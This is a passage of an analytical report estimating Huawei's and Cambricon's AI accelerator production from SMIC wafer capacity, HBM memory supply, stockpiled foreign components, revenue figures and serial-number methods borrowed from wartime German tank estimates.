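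Tom's Hardware's *Huawei, China's only hope for homegrown AI hardware, prioritizes Ascend AI processors* similarly argued after the 2024 report that servers earn Huawei more than phones and are more important to the company.

This argument is stronger for China as a whole than for Huawei, which can't openly order from TSMC. When Huawei lost the supply of its own chips after 2020, it had to use Qualcomm processors limited to 4G. It regained first place in China's phone market only in 2025, after five years, so it would be reluctant to go back to such processors. TechInsights found that Huawei's average selling price had fallen 29% in a year by the second quarter of 2025 and suggested that the company was struggling at the high end without a better chip. That gives Huawei a reason to put more advanced chips into its phones.

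Phone chips are also useful for developing new manufacturing methods, because a small die is easier to make on an immature process. Huawei's stacked logic reached phones in 2026, but Epoch AI doesn't expect it in an Ascend AI chip until 2030. So even a company that cared mainly about AI would have some reason to keep making phone chips.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that Huawei is protecting its phone production. MediaTek's and Qualcomm's shipments fell by more than 30% in the second quarter, while HiSilicon's market share rose from 4% to 5%. Counterpoint says HiSilicon's shipments still declined, because a fall in mid-tier chips outweighed growth in premium ones. But the whole market was 21% smaller than a year earlier, so the rounded shares imply almost level volumes. DIGITIMES found that Huawei was the only brand in China whose sales grew, and it raised its estimate of HiSilicon's 5G phone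 chips by 3.8 million. If that revision covers one quarter, it amounts to about 4,600 wafers a month, more than Cambricon's top chips would need. Neither account is consistent with a large cut in phone production.

Huawei therefore seems more likely to keep its phone volumes roughly steady in 2026 and early 2027 and give accelerators most of any new capacity. A cut in phone production would be more plausible if Huawei had much more HBM, because it could then sell the Ascend chips made on the wafers it moved from phones.

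### Forecasting a decision

A fab's capacity changes slowly because ordering tools, installing them and getting them working takes months or years. These steps leave traces in accounts and customs data. The allocation share can change much faster because phone and accelerator wafers go through many of the same machines. Managers can start fewer Kirin wafers one month and reverse the decision the next.

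Past behaviour isn't a reliable guide either. The 2024 shift is a single case without published numbers, and its causes (low yields and one shared facility) may no longer apply. The allocation also depends on things that are hard to predict, including HBM supply, phone sales and whether Washington allows Nvidia to sell to China. Officials can also override commercial considerations. Ahmad and Wagner report, for example, that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government directed it to. It is better to forecast with two or three separate shares, each tied to a stated policy, than to fit a trend.

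Two public signs would suggest that Huawei had moved wafers away from phones: long waits for new Kirin models while rival brands remain in stock, and a switch to bought-in processors in its mid-range models. HiSilicon's quarterly shipments would also show a lasting cut, but only about six months after SMIC started fewer phone wafers. A falling market share would be less reliable evidence, because it also depends on how many phones other companies sell.

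A shift of wafers between accelerator companies would show up in the annual production that Cambricon reports. If production fell well below target despite strong orders, that would suggest Cambricon had lost wafers to Huawei, unless memory had limited production. TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) reports growing attention to how SMIC will allocate its capacity. SMIC's utilisation is a much less useful sign of a shift, because a line can be equally full making phone chips or accelerators.

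## When do memory and foreign-made parts decide the number?

Even with an exact count of the SMIC wafers used for Ascends, an analyst could overestimate Huawei's output several times over, because a logic die can't become an accelerator without memory. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to make enough HBM in 2026 for at most 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million if it had memory for every advanced logic die.

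The 5 million is an upper limit, since it seems to leave no wafers for phone chips. SMIC would produce about that many in a year at a 20% die yield if 52,500 wafers a month went to Ascends, which is midway between SemiAnalysis's capacity figures for the end of 2025 and for 2026. But even 10,000 wafers a month, at nine finished 910Cs per wafer, would yield over a million accelerators a year, more than three times as many as the memory supply allows.

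Patel and colleagues add that Chinese officials asked Washington to loosen controls on HBM in the 2025 trade talks, rather than asking for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. This supports the view that memory was the scarcer input, though negotiators may have asked for HBM partly because they thought they could get it.

### From memory wafers to accelerators

HBM consists of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, in an unusual package. A memory maker stacks eight or more DRAM dies on a base die and connects the layers with tiny vertical wires. The calculation resembles the one for logic:

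HBM stacks per year = 12 × memory wafer starts per month × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per stack × stacking yield

Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million memory stacks in 2026. Each 910C needs eight, so that is enough for 250,000 accelerators before packaging losses, the bottom of their range of 250,000 to 300,000. If 75–80% of packages survive, the same memory is enough for only 190,000 to 200,000.

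CXMT had plenty of wafers but lacked the equipment to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. It was on course for about 300,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis thought that less than half of that capacity could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year. In the SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses, CXMT allocates 8.6% of its DRAM wafers to HBM in 2026 and 20% in 2028. Memory output therefore also depends on an allocation share, which managers can change. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports that DRAM costs rose by an estimated 50% in the last quarter of 2025, which makes ordinary memory a more attractive use of the wafers.

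AI Frontiers' best guess is that Chinese companies will make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for about 600,000 AI chips. This estimate assumes eight stacks per chip and a packaging yield of 70%, so the arithmetic works only if "dies" means stacks. Seven million individual dies would make fewer than 900,000 eight-die stacks, enough for fewer than 80,000 chips.

Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, can supply Huawei with enough HBM in 2026 for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs. Each chip uses four 24 GB stacks, so Huawei needs 1.2 million stacks at an 80% packaging yield. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, and that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT. On those assumptions, the two companies make about 1.55 million stacks in total, which hold as much memory as 2.3 million of the 910C's 16 GB stacks.

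The table puts all three estimates in 16 GB stacks, assuming that SemiAnalysis and AI Frontiers were already counting stacks of that size.

| Estimate | Published | Suppliers | HBM stacks in 2026 | 910Cs at an 80% packaging yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | CXMT | 2 million | 200,000 |
| AI Frontiers | February 2026 | All Chinese makers | 7 million | 700,000 |
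| Epoch AI | 2026 | CXMT and XMC | 2.3 million | 230,000 |

The two lower estimates agree well, but Epoch AI takes CXMT's wafer numbers from SemiAnalysis, so they aren't independent.

Wafer counts still give some reason to prefer the lower estimates. On SemiAnalysis's schedule, CXMT's HBM lines grow from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month during 2026. Assuming steady growth and a five-month lag, chips finished that year would use roughly 105,000 wafers. If the dies are about 120 mm², which is also an assumption, each wafer holds 528. Epoch AI's estimate would then require about 20% of the dies to end up in working stacks, while AI Frontiers' estimate of 7 million stacks would require practically every die to work.

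One way to reach 7 million is to multiply the year-end rate of 30,000 by twelve and assume a yield of about 30%. AI Frontiers may have used a very different method, and it calls its estimates highly uncertain. But the figure looks too high unless China has much more HBM capacity than SemiAnalysis estimates.

### CXMT's ramp in late 2026

Reports from the second half of 2026 also fit the lower estimates better. In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* said CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation of memory in Nvidia's H200. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this risk production, which means running wafers before a process is fully proven, and suggests mass production could follow in 2027.

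Two months later, CXMT was still preparing for production, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). It had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production by the end of the year. Only 20–30% of its HBM3E chips were usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. In tests, CXMT's chips performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3.

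A yield of 20–30% is close to the 20% that Epoch AI's estimate implies. The comparison is rough because Reuters' sources may have meant the yield of single dies or of whole stacks, and Epoch AI's figure may not refer to HBM3E. If CXMT reached 70%, the same wafers would give about 2.5 to 3.5 times as many stacks.

HBM3E from a line that starts up in November or December can't reach finished accelerators until 2027. Huawei's domestic HBM in 2026 must therefore be mostly an older type, and none of these reports gives its volume. AI Frontiers wrote in February that CXMT was making second-generation HBM and still developing the third, so a large supply of HBM3 early in the year seems unlikely.

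Prices and sales suggest that supply was short, but they don't measure output. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Huawei raised the indicated price of a 950DT card by 20–50% in two months, to more than RMB250,000 (about $37,000), nearly twice the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) adds that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened. However, prices also rise when demand grows, and Cambricon could have been short of wafers rather than memory.

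Huawei doesn't seem to expect domestic memory to be enough for its next generation either. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) covers a report by The Information that Huawei told some customers its coming 960DT would largely use Korean HBM, and asked them to supply that memory themselves. If they do, an estimate based on Huawei's own memory supply will be too low.

### How Huawei's designs stretch the memory

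How much memory limits chip output depends on what memory the designer puts in each package. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same compute dies. The 950DT has up to 144 GB of HBM and 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory but only 1.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth, half as much as the 910C.

Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones and laptops. It cites the chip's low memory bandwidth and its mass production in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR. A purported photograph also shows the memory modules too far from the compute dies for HBM.

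The inference is good but not certain, because Huawei announced in 2025 that it would use "proprietary" HBM, as AI Frontiers notes, and Epoch AI allows that CXMT may have designed a custom memory somewhere between the two types. If the memory is custom, the 950PR might compete to some degree with other Ascend chips for scarce HBM stacks, which would affect the estimate.

Slow memory matters less for some work. When a language model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data moved. It then writes the answer piece by piece (decode) and has to read its stored parameters again and again. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill and saves its HBM for the 950DT, which suits decode. In 2025, Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them at scale. They were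 probably too pessimistic, because they didn't consider running the two stages on different chips.

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 shows how much the substitution matters.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM acquired by the end of 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 |

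Half of the 1.5 million units need no HBM, and only 16% use Chinese HBM. The 950PR figure comes from a shipment plan that Tom's Hardware reported, so it reflects planned shipments, not Huawei's actual production.

Neither unit counts nor H100-equivalents reflect the memory bandwidth lost in the change. All the 950PRs together have only as much bandwidth as 300,000 950DTs would.

Huawei can also put less HBM in each chip. Epoch AI assumes the 950DTs of 2026 are a 96 GB version with four stacks of eight dies, not the 144 GB version with four stacks of twelve. The larger version would need 50% more memory dies per chip, so the same supply would be enough for 160,000 chips instead of 240,000.

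If each accelerator used less HBM, logic wafers could become scarce again, but Huawei wasn't near that point in 2026. At 26 finished accelerators per wafer, Epoch AI's figure of 1.07 million Ascend 950s would require about 3,400 wafers a month, or about 6,900 if N+3 has twice the assumed defect density. SMIC could probably spare either amount, even if its advanced capacity was at the low end of the published range.

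### The HBM stockpile

China acquired about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024, according to Patel and colleagues. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the controls' announcement and enforcement. AI Frontiers gives the same total, so it probably relies on the same count.

Thirteen million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs if none fail in packaging, or 1.3 million at an 80% packaging yield. Epoch AI estimates what was left at the start of 2026 like this:

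1. The stacks held 16 GB each, or 208 million GB in total. If 80% went to Huawei, it had 166 million GB.
2. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. At an 80% packaging yield, these used up 122 million GB.
3. The remaining 45 million GB could support 280,000 more 910Cs.

The result is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers, so it is very sensitive to the inputs. The remainder would support only 150,000 chips if Huawei got 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, and 410,000 if it got 90%.

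Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, and their shipment figures fit that. They put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. After those shipments, Epoch AI's calculation would leave enough memory for fewer than 60,000 more 910Cs, if all the 2024 chips are counted as 910Bs. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the memory in chips from early 2024 came from the same 13 million stacks.

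Epoch AI raises its estimate from 280,000 to 430,000 because it thinks smuggled HBM met part of Huawei's needs in 2025, leaving more of the stockpile unused. It infers the amount smuggled from unusually high revenue at two memory distributors, assuming a price of $15 per GB, and calls the result highly speculative. However, Stan quotes a Shenzhen broker who said the price of one unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year, which is about $170 per GB for a 24 GB stack. Distributors surely charge less than the last broker in the chain, but if their prices rose at a similar rate, the same revenue in late 2026 would represent far less memory than $15 per GB implies.

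The leftover memory stacks were largely HBM2E, an older type that is too slow for the 950DT, and the stacks are also too small for it. Huawei can use them up only by continuing to make 910Cs.

### TSMC's dies in Huawei's chips

Huawei also had a stockpile of foreign logic dies. SemiAnalysis estimates that it received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in breach of export controls. TrendForce reports that CSIS's sources put the number at over 2 million, enough for 1 million 910Cs. Epoch AI mentions about $500 million of 7 nm wafers, which at an assumed $10,000 each would be 50,000 wafers holding 4 million dies. The yield would then be about 73% using SemiAnalysis's estimate and 50% using CSIS's. Both are believable for TSMC, especially if Huawei accepted some partly defective dies.

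Teardowns confirm that these parts reached finished accelerators. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights took apart multiple samples of the 910C and concluded that TSMC had made the dies. TechInsights also found an older type of HBM, which GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’* identifies as HBM2E from both Samsung and SK Hynix. A few samples can't show what share of all 910Cs had foreign dies.

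The foreign-made share could be very large. SemiAnalysis counts just under 2 million dies in the Ascend chips that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. With packaging losses of 20–25%, Huawei would have used about 2.5 to 2.6 million. A stockpile of 2.9 million foreign-made dies could have supplied all of them. If the stockpile held only 2 million, SMIC would have had to supply about 600,000 over the two years, or roughly 1,000 wafers a month at a 30% yield.

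McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, suspects that TSMC made the vast majority of 910B and 910C dies, or even all of them, because Huawei's roadmap has the 950 performing worse than the 910C. That drop would make sense if Huawei were moving from TSMC's process to SMIC's. TSMC is unlikely to have made all the dies, since there are reports of SMIC's yields on 910B and 910C dies. It plausibly made most of the dies in the chips that Huawei finished, though SMIC may have made many more dies that are still waiting for memory.

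This weakens one of the checks on SMIC's capacity. Huawei's shipments can't confirm the estimate of 6,500 to 13,000 Ascend wafers a month in 2025, because TSMC's dies could account for them. If Ascends took only about 1,000 wafers a month, the known uses of SMIC's advanced lines add up to about 13,500 to 23,000 wafers a month. That total fits Nikkei Asia's figure of under 20,000 much more easily than the total based on the higher Ascend estimate.

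Crediting foreign dies to SMIC can also distort estimates of its yield or wafer use. Suppose Huawei packages 2 million dies in a year, of which TSMC made 1.2 million, and SMIC used 50,000 wafers to make the other 800,000. Those wafers held 4 million dies, so SMIC's yield was 20%. An analyst who assumes that SMIC made all 2 million will calculate a yield of 50% from the correct wafer count, or a total of 125,000 wafers from the correct yield.

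### When the stocks run out

In that example, suppose the bank is empty the next year and SMIC doubles its Ascend wafers at the same yield. SMIC then makes 1.6 million dies, and Huawei's supply falls by a fifth even though SMIC's output has doubled. The analyst who calculated a yield of 50% would have predicted 4 million dies.

Patel and colleagues expected memory to cause a fall like this in 2026. They thought the TSMC dies would last until about the middle of the year and that SMIC could easily replace them. But they expected that, without smuggling, running out of foreign HBM would cut Huawei's output from 805,000 Ascends to 300,000 or fewer, even though SMIC's advanced capacity would grow by a third. Epoch AI's much higher figure for 2026 depends on the 950PR and on a stockpile that lasted longer.

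On Epoch AI's figures, the HBM stockpile would be gone by 2027. In 2026, the stockpile and Chinese HBM together support 670,000 Ascends. If CXMT's HBM lines keep growing on SemiAnalysis's schedule, to 55,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, and Huawei's share of their output slips to 70%, Chinese HBM alone would support about 820,000 chips in 2027. That assumes the same yields and 96 GB per chip, and Huawei will probably want more memory in the Ascend 960. If growth instead stalled for six months from August 2026, the 2027 figure would be about 580,000. Huawei would then make fewer accelerators with HBM in 2027 than in 2026, even though CXMT would have started more than twice as many HBM wafers for them.

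## How large is the combined error, and what can reduce it?

Plausible ranges for capacity, allocation and yield together imply an output of 0.4 to 2.2 million 910C-type accelerators a year, assuming memory supply is not a constraint. Of the three inputs, better evidence about allocation would narrow that range the most. Sales figures or serial numbers could narrow it further, because they count chips without relying on estimates of any of these inputs.

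### Multiplying the errors

This illustration assumes that SMIC makes every die, with 80 dies per wafer, two dies per package and a packaging yield of 75%. The output equation then becomes:

Accelerators per year = 360 × wafers per month × allocation share × die yield

The earlier evidence supports roughly 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month, an allocation share of 15–50% and a die yield of 20–50%. Output is about 0.2 million accelerators a year if every input is at the bottom of its range, and about 4 million if every input is at the top.

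Those extremes are unlikely if the inputs are independent, because all three errors would have to point the same way. A more realistic calculation treats each range as a 90% interval, with a 5% chance that the truth lies below it and a 5% chance that it lies above. The inputs multiply, so their logarithms add. For independent inputs with bell-shaped errors on a log scale, the squares of the log widths also add:

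Combined spread = exp(√((ln 2.25)² + (ln 3.33)² + (ln 2.5)²)) ≈ 5.6

On a log scale, the midpoints of the ranges are 30,000 wafers, a 27% share and a 32% yield, which together give about 940,000 accelerators. Dividing and multiplying this estimate by the square root of 5.6 gives the interval of 0.4 to 2.2 million.

| Input | Range | High ÷ low | Share of variance | Combined spread if this input were known exactly |
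| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allocation share | 15–50% | 3.3 | 49% | 3.4-fold |
| Die yield | 20–50% | 2.5 | 28% | 4.3-fold |
| Wafers per month | 20,000–45,000 | 2.25 | 22% | 4.5-fold |

Even if SMIC's exact advanced capacity were known, the estimate would still have a 4.5-fold range. Capacity gets most of the public attention, but it contributes the least error of the three main inputs. The remaining inputs add little error. For example, letting the packaging yield vary from 60% to 85% widens the combined spread only from 5.6-fold to 5.8-fold.

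The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The ranges come from published estimates and anonymous reports, and nobody has shown how often such ranges are right. If each had only a 70% chance of containing the true value, the combined 90% interval would span a factor of about 15.

### Correlated inputs and the memory cap

Capacity and allocation probably aren't independent. If 13,000 wafers a month go to Huawei's phones first, the share left for everything else is 35% when monthly capacity is 20,000 wafers and 71% when it is 45,000. Higher capacity then means a higher allocation share, so the errors reinforce each other. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two, the combined spread grows to 7.2-fold.

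The correlation can also be negative. An analyst who trusts Morgan Stanley's figure of 7,000 wafers a month for AI chips has to assume a lower share if total capacity is higher. A correlation of −0.5 would shrink the spread to 4.1-fold. But it's simpler for this analyst to drop both inputs and use the 7,000 directly, which gives 0.5 to 1.3 million accelerators over the same range of yields. (That range is too narrow, since it treats the bank's estimate as exact.)

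Yield can also affect allocation, because a higher yield makes accelerators a better use of scarce wafers. An analyst who takes all three inputs from one optimistic source will probably overestimate all three. If every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.5, the spread is 11-fold.

A memory shortage would change the estimate much more. Suppose there is only enough HBM for 600,000 accelerators. In the illustration, there is about an 80% chance that SMIC could make logic dies for more than that, so memory would probably set the total. The 90% interval shrinks to 0.4–0.6 million accelerators. If the memory supply is known only to within a factor of two, at enough for 0.42–0.85 million accelerators, the interval is about 0.37–0.8 million. Most of the remaining error then comes from memory, and learning SMIC's allocation share would reduce it very little.

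### Dividing revenue by price

Analysts can avoid all these inputs if they know a company's chip revenue and prices. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales this way. It takes the quarterly AI hardware revenue that Nvidia reports, splits it between chip models using remarks from earnings calls, and divides each part by an estimated average price, such as $33,000–42,000 for a B200-type chip.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% too many, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too few. These errors partly offset each other, so the total was only about 2% too low. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set its Blackwell prices too high.

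The Hopper result is a weaker test than it looks, because Epoch AI had already used Huang's disclosure to adjust its Hopper prices. For Blackwell, Huang's slide showed 6 million because he counted the two dies in each package as separate processors. Comparing the model's estimate directly with that number would wrongly suggest that the model had missed more than half of Nvidia's Blackwells.

This method can therefore achieve an error of about 15% with good disclosures. The error can be much larger without them, as it was for Amazon's Trainium2 chip. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million of these chips, based on satellite images of two data-centre sites, company statements and assumptions about those sites' share of all Trainium2 chips. A month later, Amazon put the number at just over 1.4 million. The estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure, even though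 Epoch AI had good evidence about the largest sites.

A supply-chain forecast did better in that case. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used allocations of TSMC's packaging capacity to predict that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. Epoch AI considers that forecast quite consistent with Amazon's total. So a check based on customers isn't automatically more reliable than one based on factories.

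For Huawei, both revenue and price are uncertain. Tom's Hardware reported that the company was preparing for $12 billion in AI chip revenue. That would equal 600,000 chips at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT, but about 320,000 at the $37,000 Huawei was reportedly asking in late 2026. For $12 billion to cover 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026, the average price would have to be $8,000. That may not be absurd, since half of those chips are 950PRs with cheaper memory, but Epoch AI notes that even the 950DT has no authoritative price.

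It's also unclear what the revenue covers. In one cost breakdown that Epoch AI cites, a complete server with eight Nvidia H100s sells for about 38% more than the chips alone. If Huawei's $12 billion included a similar premium for servers, each chip count above would fall by more than a quarter. Chips that Huawei installs in its own cloud may never appear as sales, and including them would raise the counts.

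Analysts can estimate an unknown chip price from the cost of the chip's parts. Epoch AI does this for Google's TPUs by adding up the cost of the logic dies, HBM, packaging and other components, then applying the profit margin of Google's supplier, Broadcom. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. This method would be a poor check on estimates of Huawei's chip output, because the cost of a logic die depends on SMIC's yield. An analyst who assumed too high a yield would overestimate the number of chips made from the wafers. The same assumption would make the estimated price too low and inflate the number of chips calculated from revenue, so the two estimates could agree even though both were wrong.

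A fully independent revenue estimate would greatly reduce the error, even if it were accurate only to within a factor of two. Combining it with the wafer estimate would narrow the range from 5.6-fold to 1.9-fold, with about 86% of the weight on the revenue estimate.

### Reported units and borrowed estimates

Epoch AI uses much better evidence for Cambricon than for Huawei, although Cambricon is the smaller company. Cambricon reported selling 117,436 units in 2025, so an analyst only has to subtract the small chips that don't go into data centres.

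Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold about 13,900 of these small chips in 2024. Revenue from them was 6.54 million yuan, so the average price was about 470 yuan. In 2025 their revenue was 3.39 million yuan, or about 7,200 chips at the same price. Subtracting those leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590 accelerators.

The 2024 step is shaky because Epoch AI treats Cambricon's entire production that year, about 25,000 units, as Siyuan 590s sold, although the company presumably made some small chips too. Outside estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 accelerators support the figure. Reports that ByteDance bought about 20,000 also support it, because ByteDance is widely thought to be Cambricon's largest customer, and the largest customer accounted for 79% of revenue.

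But even a large error in this step would change the 2025 estimate by only a few percent, because the total is reported. If the small chips cost half as much as Epoch AI assumes, Cambricon sold about 103,000 accelerators, and if they cost twice as much, it sold about 114,000.

Epoch AI's Huawei figures have no such anchor, because they combine other analysts' estimates. For 2025, these disagree about both the total and the mix:

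| Source of the estimate | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | Not given | About 300,000 | Not given |
| US Commerce Department | Not given | Not given | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI's synthesis | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |

Epoch AI follows SemiAnalysis most closely because SemiAnalysis's work is much more detailed. That's reasonable, but it means their two totals count as roughly one piece of evidence. The Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, in which case it measures something different.

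Epoch AI writes that most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two, but its interval for Huawei's 2025 output, 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents, spans a factor of only 1.4. Bernstein's mix would come to about 390,000 at Epoch AI's conversion rates, below that interval. The interval therefore seems too narrow for a company that publishes no unit sales, and a factor of two would be easier to defend.

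Epoch AI notes that its 2026 median estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. But half of Epoch AI's total comes from a reported shipment plan for the 950PR. If both numbers come from Huawei's own plans, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Huawei's public statements set only loose limits on the estimate. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's leader, said Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China. If he meant units, then Nvidia's sales in China, which export controls had reduced, are a minimum for Ascend sales. Huawei acknowledged that Nvidia's market share in China is hard to measure.

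### Tenders, customs records and teardowns

Procurement records can provide a price and a minimum number of chips. If a state-owned company publishes a contract for 1,000 servers with eight Ascends each, someone has presumably agreed to supply 8,000 accelerators. Adding up such contracts would miss private buyers, including the internet companies that buy many of China's AI chips. It could also count some chips twice if a server maker and its customer both publish a purchase, or include servers that the buyer never orders under a framework contract. Procurement data are therefore better for testing a very low estimate than for producing a central one.

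Customs records are more useful for estimating imports of competing chips than China's own output, because an Ascend made and sold in China never crosses a border. However, Nanos and colleagues found that the value of servers China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China, largely because China records imports by where the goods were made.

The customs category also includes ordinary servers. Shipments recorded from Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, from which Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the machines contain AI chips. They count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 Nvidia chips. These chips add to China's stock of computing power but don't count as Chinese production. Customs data could help estimate Huawei's output more directly if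 they separated HBM from other memory.

Teardowns can show who made a chip and when. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* found that TSMC made the laptop's processor, which was packaged in week 35 of 2020, shortly before American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC. Some observers had taken the chip for a breakthrough in Chinese manufacturing. Without the teardown, an analyst might have credited SMIC with a new process and with wafers it never made.

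Date codes could do the same for accelerators. Ascend chips from successive months would show when SMIC's dies replaced the TSMC dies that Bloomberg reported in 910C samples. This would take more than a handful of chips, though. If five randomly chosen 910Cs all had TSMC dies, SMIC could still have made the dies for up to 45% of all 910Cs, at 95% confidence. If 30 chips all had TSMC dies, the limit would fall below 10%. An analyst would still need a separate estimate of total output to convert that share into a number of chips.

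### Serial numbers and German tanks

The best precedent for estimating an adversary's output from its products comes from the Second World War. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how analysts at the American embassy in London estimated German production from markings on captured equipment. They began in 1943 with about 2,000 tyres and moved on to tanks, trucks, guns and rockets.

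If a factory numbers its products from 1 upwards and the captured ones are a random sample, the total is roughly:

Estimated total = highest number seen + highest number seen ÷ sample size − 1

If an army captures five tanks and the highest serial number is 250, the estimated total is 250 + 250/5 − 1, or 299. The formula adds the average gap between the observed numbers because the highest number in a small sample is usually below the highest in existence.

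The real serial numbers had gaps, because German authorities gave each tank maker separate bands of numbers, and makers often left the end of a block of 100 unused when they changed models. The analysts corrected for this by looking at the last two digits. For the Mark I tank, 37% of the numbers they saw fell in the first quarter of a block and only 18% in the last, a sign that many of the higher numbers had never been used. Gearbox numbers were easier to use because they ran in one or two unbroken series for each type of tank.

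After the war, official German records made it possible to check the results.

| Date | Actual output, tanks per month | Serial-number estimate | Conventional intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The serial-number estimate was 39% too high for 1940 but within 10% for the two later dates. Conventional intelligence estimates were too high by a factor of four to eight. Ruggles and Brodie blame methods that resemble those used to estimate chip output. Analysts had extrapolated from pre-war capacity and from British and American experience, and their models had too many inputs that nobody could determine precisely. Informants' reports about individual plants were so contradictory that they could support almost any rate of output, so analysts chose whatever rate seemed reasonable.

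Capacity estimates could be accurate when analysts had precise data. Just before D-Day, Allied analysts had only two Panther tanks to examine. They used the mould numbers on the wheels' rubber tyres to estimate how many moulds existed, asked British manufacturers how much each mould could produce, and compared the result with tank types whose output they already knew. They estimated that Germany made 270 Panthers in February 1944, and the actual number was 276.

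The method also failed for the V-1 flying bomb. The analysts counted components and estimated that Germany had made 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. It probably made no more than 6,000, because a shortage of sheet metal held up final assembly while the component factories kept running. Someone who counted Ascend logic dies during a memory shortage would overestimate the number of finished AI chips in the same way.

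Poor sampling also caused errors. The analysts underestimated assault gun production by 71% in 1942 and 62% in 1943, largely because collectors had failed to record the guns' markings. The first V-2 report accounted for only 670 of 1,900 rockets, because Germany had used up many early ones in tests and numbered them in a separate series.

### What serial numbers would be needed for Ascends

Huawei has used serial numbers that would suit this method. One common format, described in a server troubleshooting manual (Huawei, 2020), contains a product code, a two-character vendor code, the year and month, and a six-character sequence number. The manual's illustrations include the label of an Atlas 800, a server for training AI models.

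Suppose serial numbers restart every month for each model, and an analyst finds those of ten randomly chosen servers of the same model and month. If the highest is 4,400, the estimate is about 4,840 servers, or 39,000 accelerators at eight per server. The 95% confidence interval would run from 4,400 to about 5,900 servers. This estimate of the model's output that month would be far more precise than one from the wafer calculation.

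The manual doesn't make clear whether the sequence really restarts each month, whether different factories share it or whether Huawei skips numbers. The format may also have changed since 2020. An analyst would need enough labels to work this out, as the wartime analysts did with tyres, and would also need to know how many accelerators each type of server holds. Numbers on the accelerator modules would be better because they would also cover chips sold outside Huawei's servers, though the analyst would have to adjust separately for spare parts.

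Getting a fair sample would probably be the hardest part. The Allies captured tanks from many units, but Ascend servers sit in guarded data centres, and the ones that appear in photographs or on the second-hand market may come from a few customers or production batches. Buyers and repair companies see many more labels, but they have little reason to share them with foreign analysts. Huawei could also easily defeat the method by switching to random serial numbers.

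## How accurate were past forecasts of China's chip industry?

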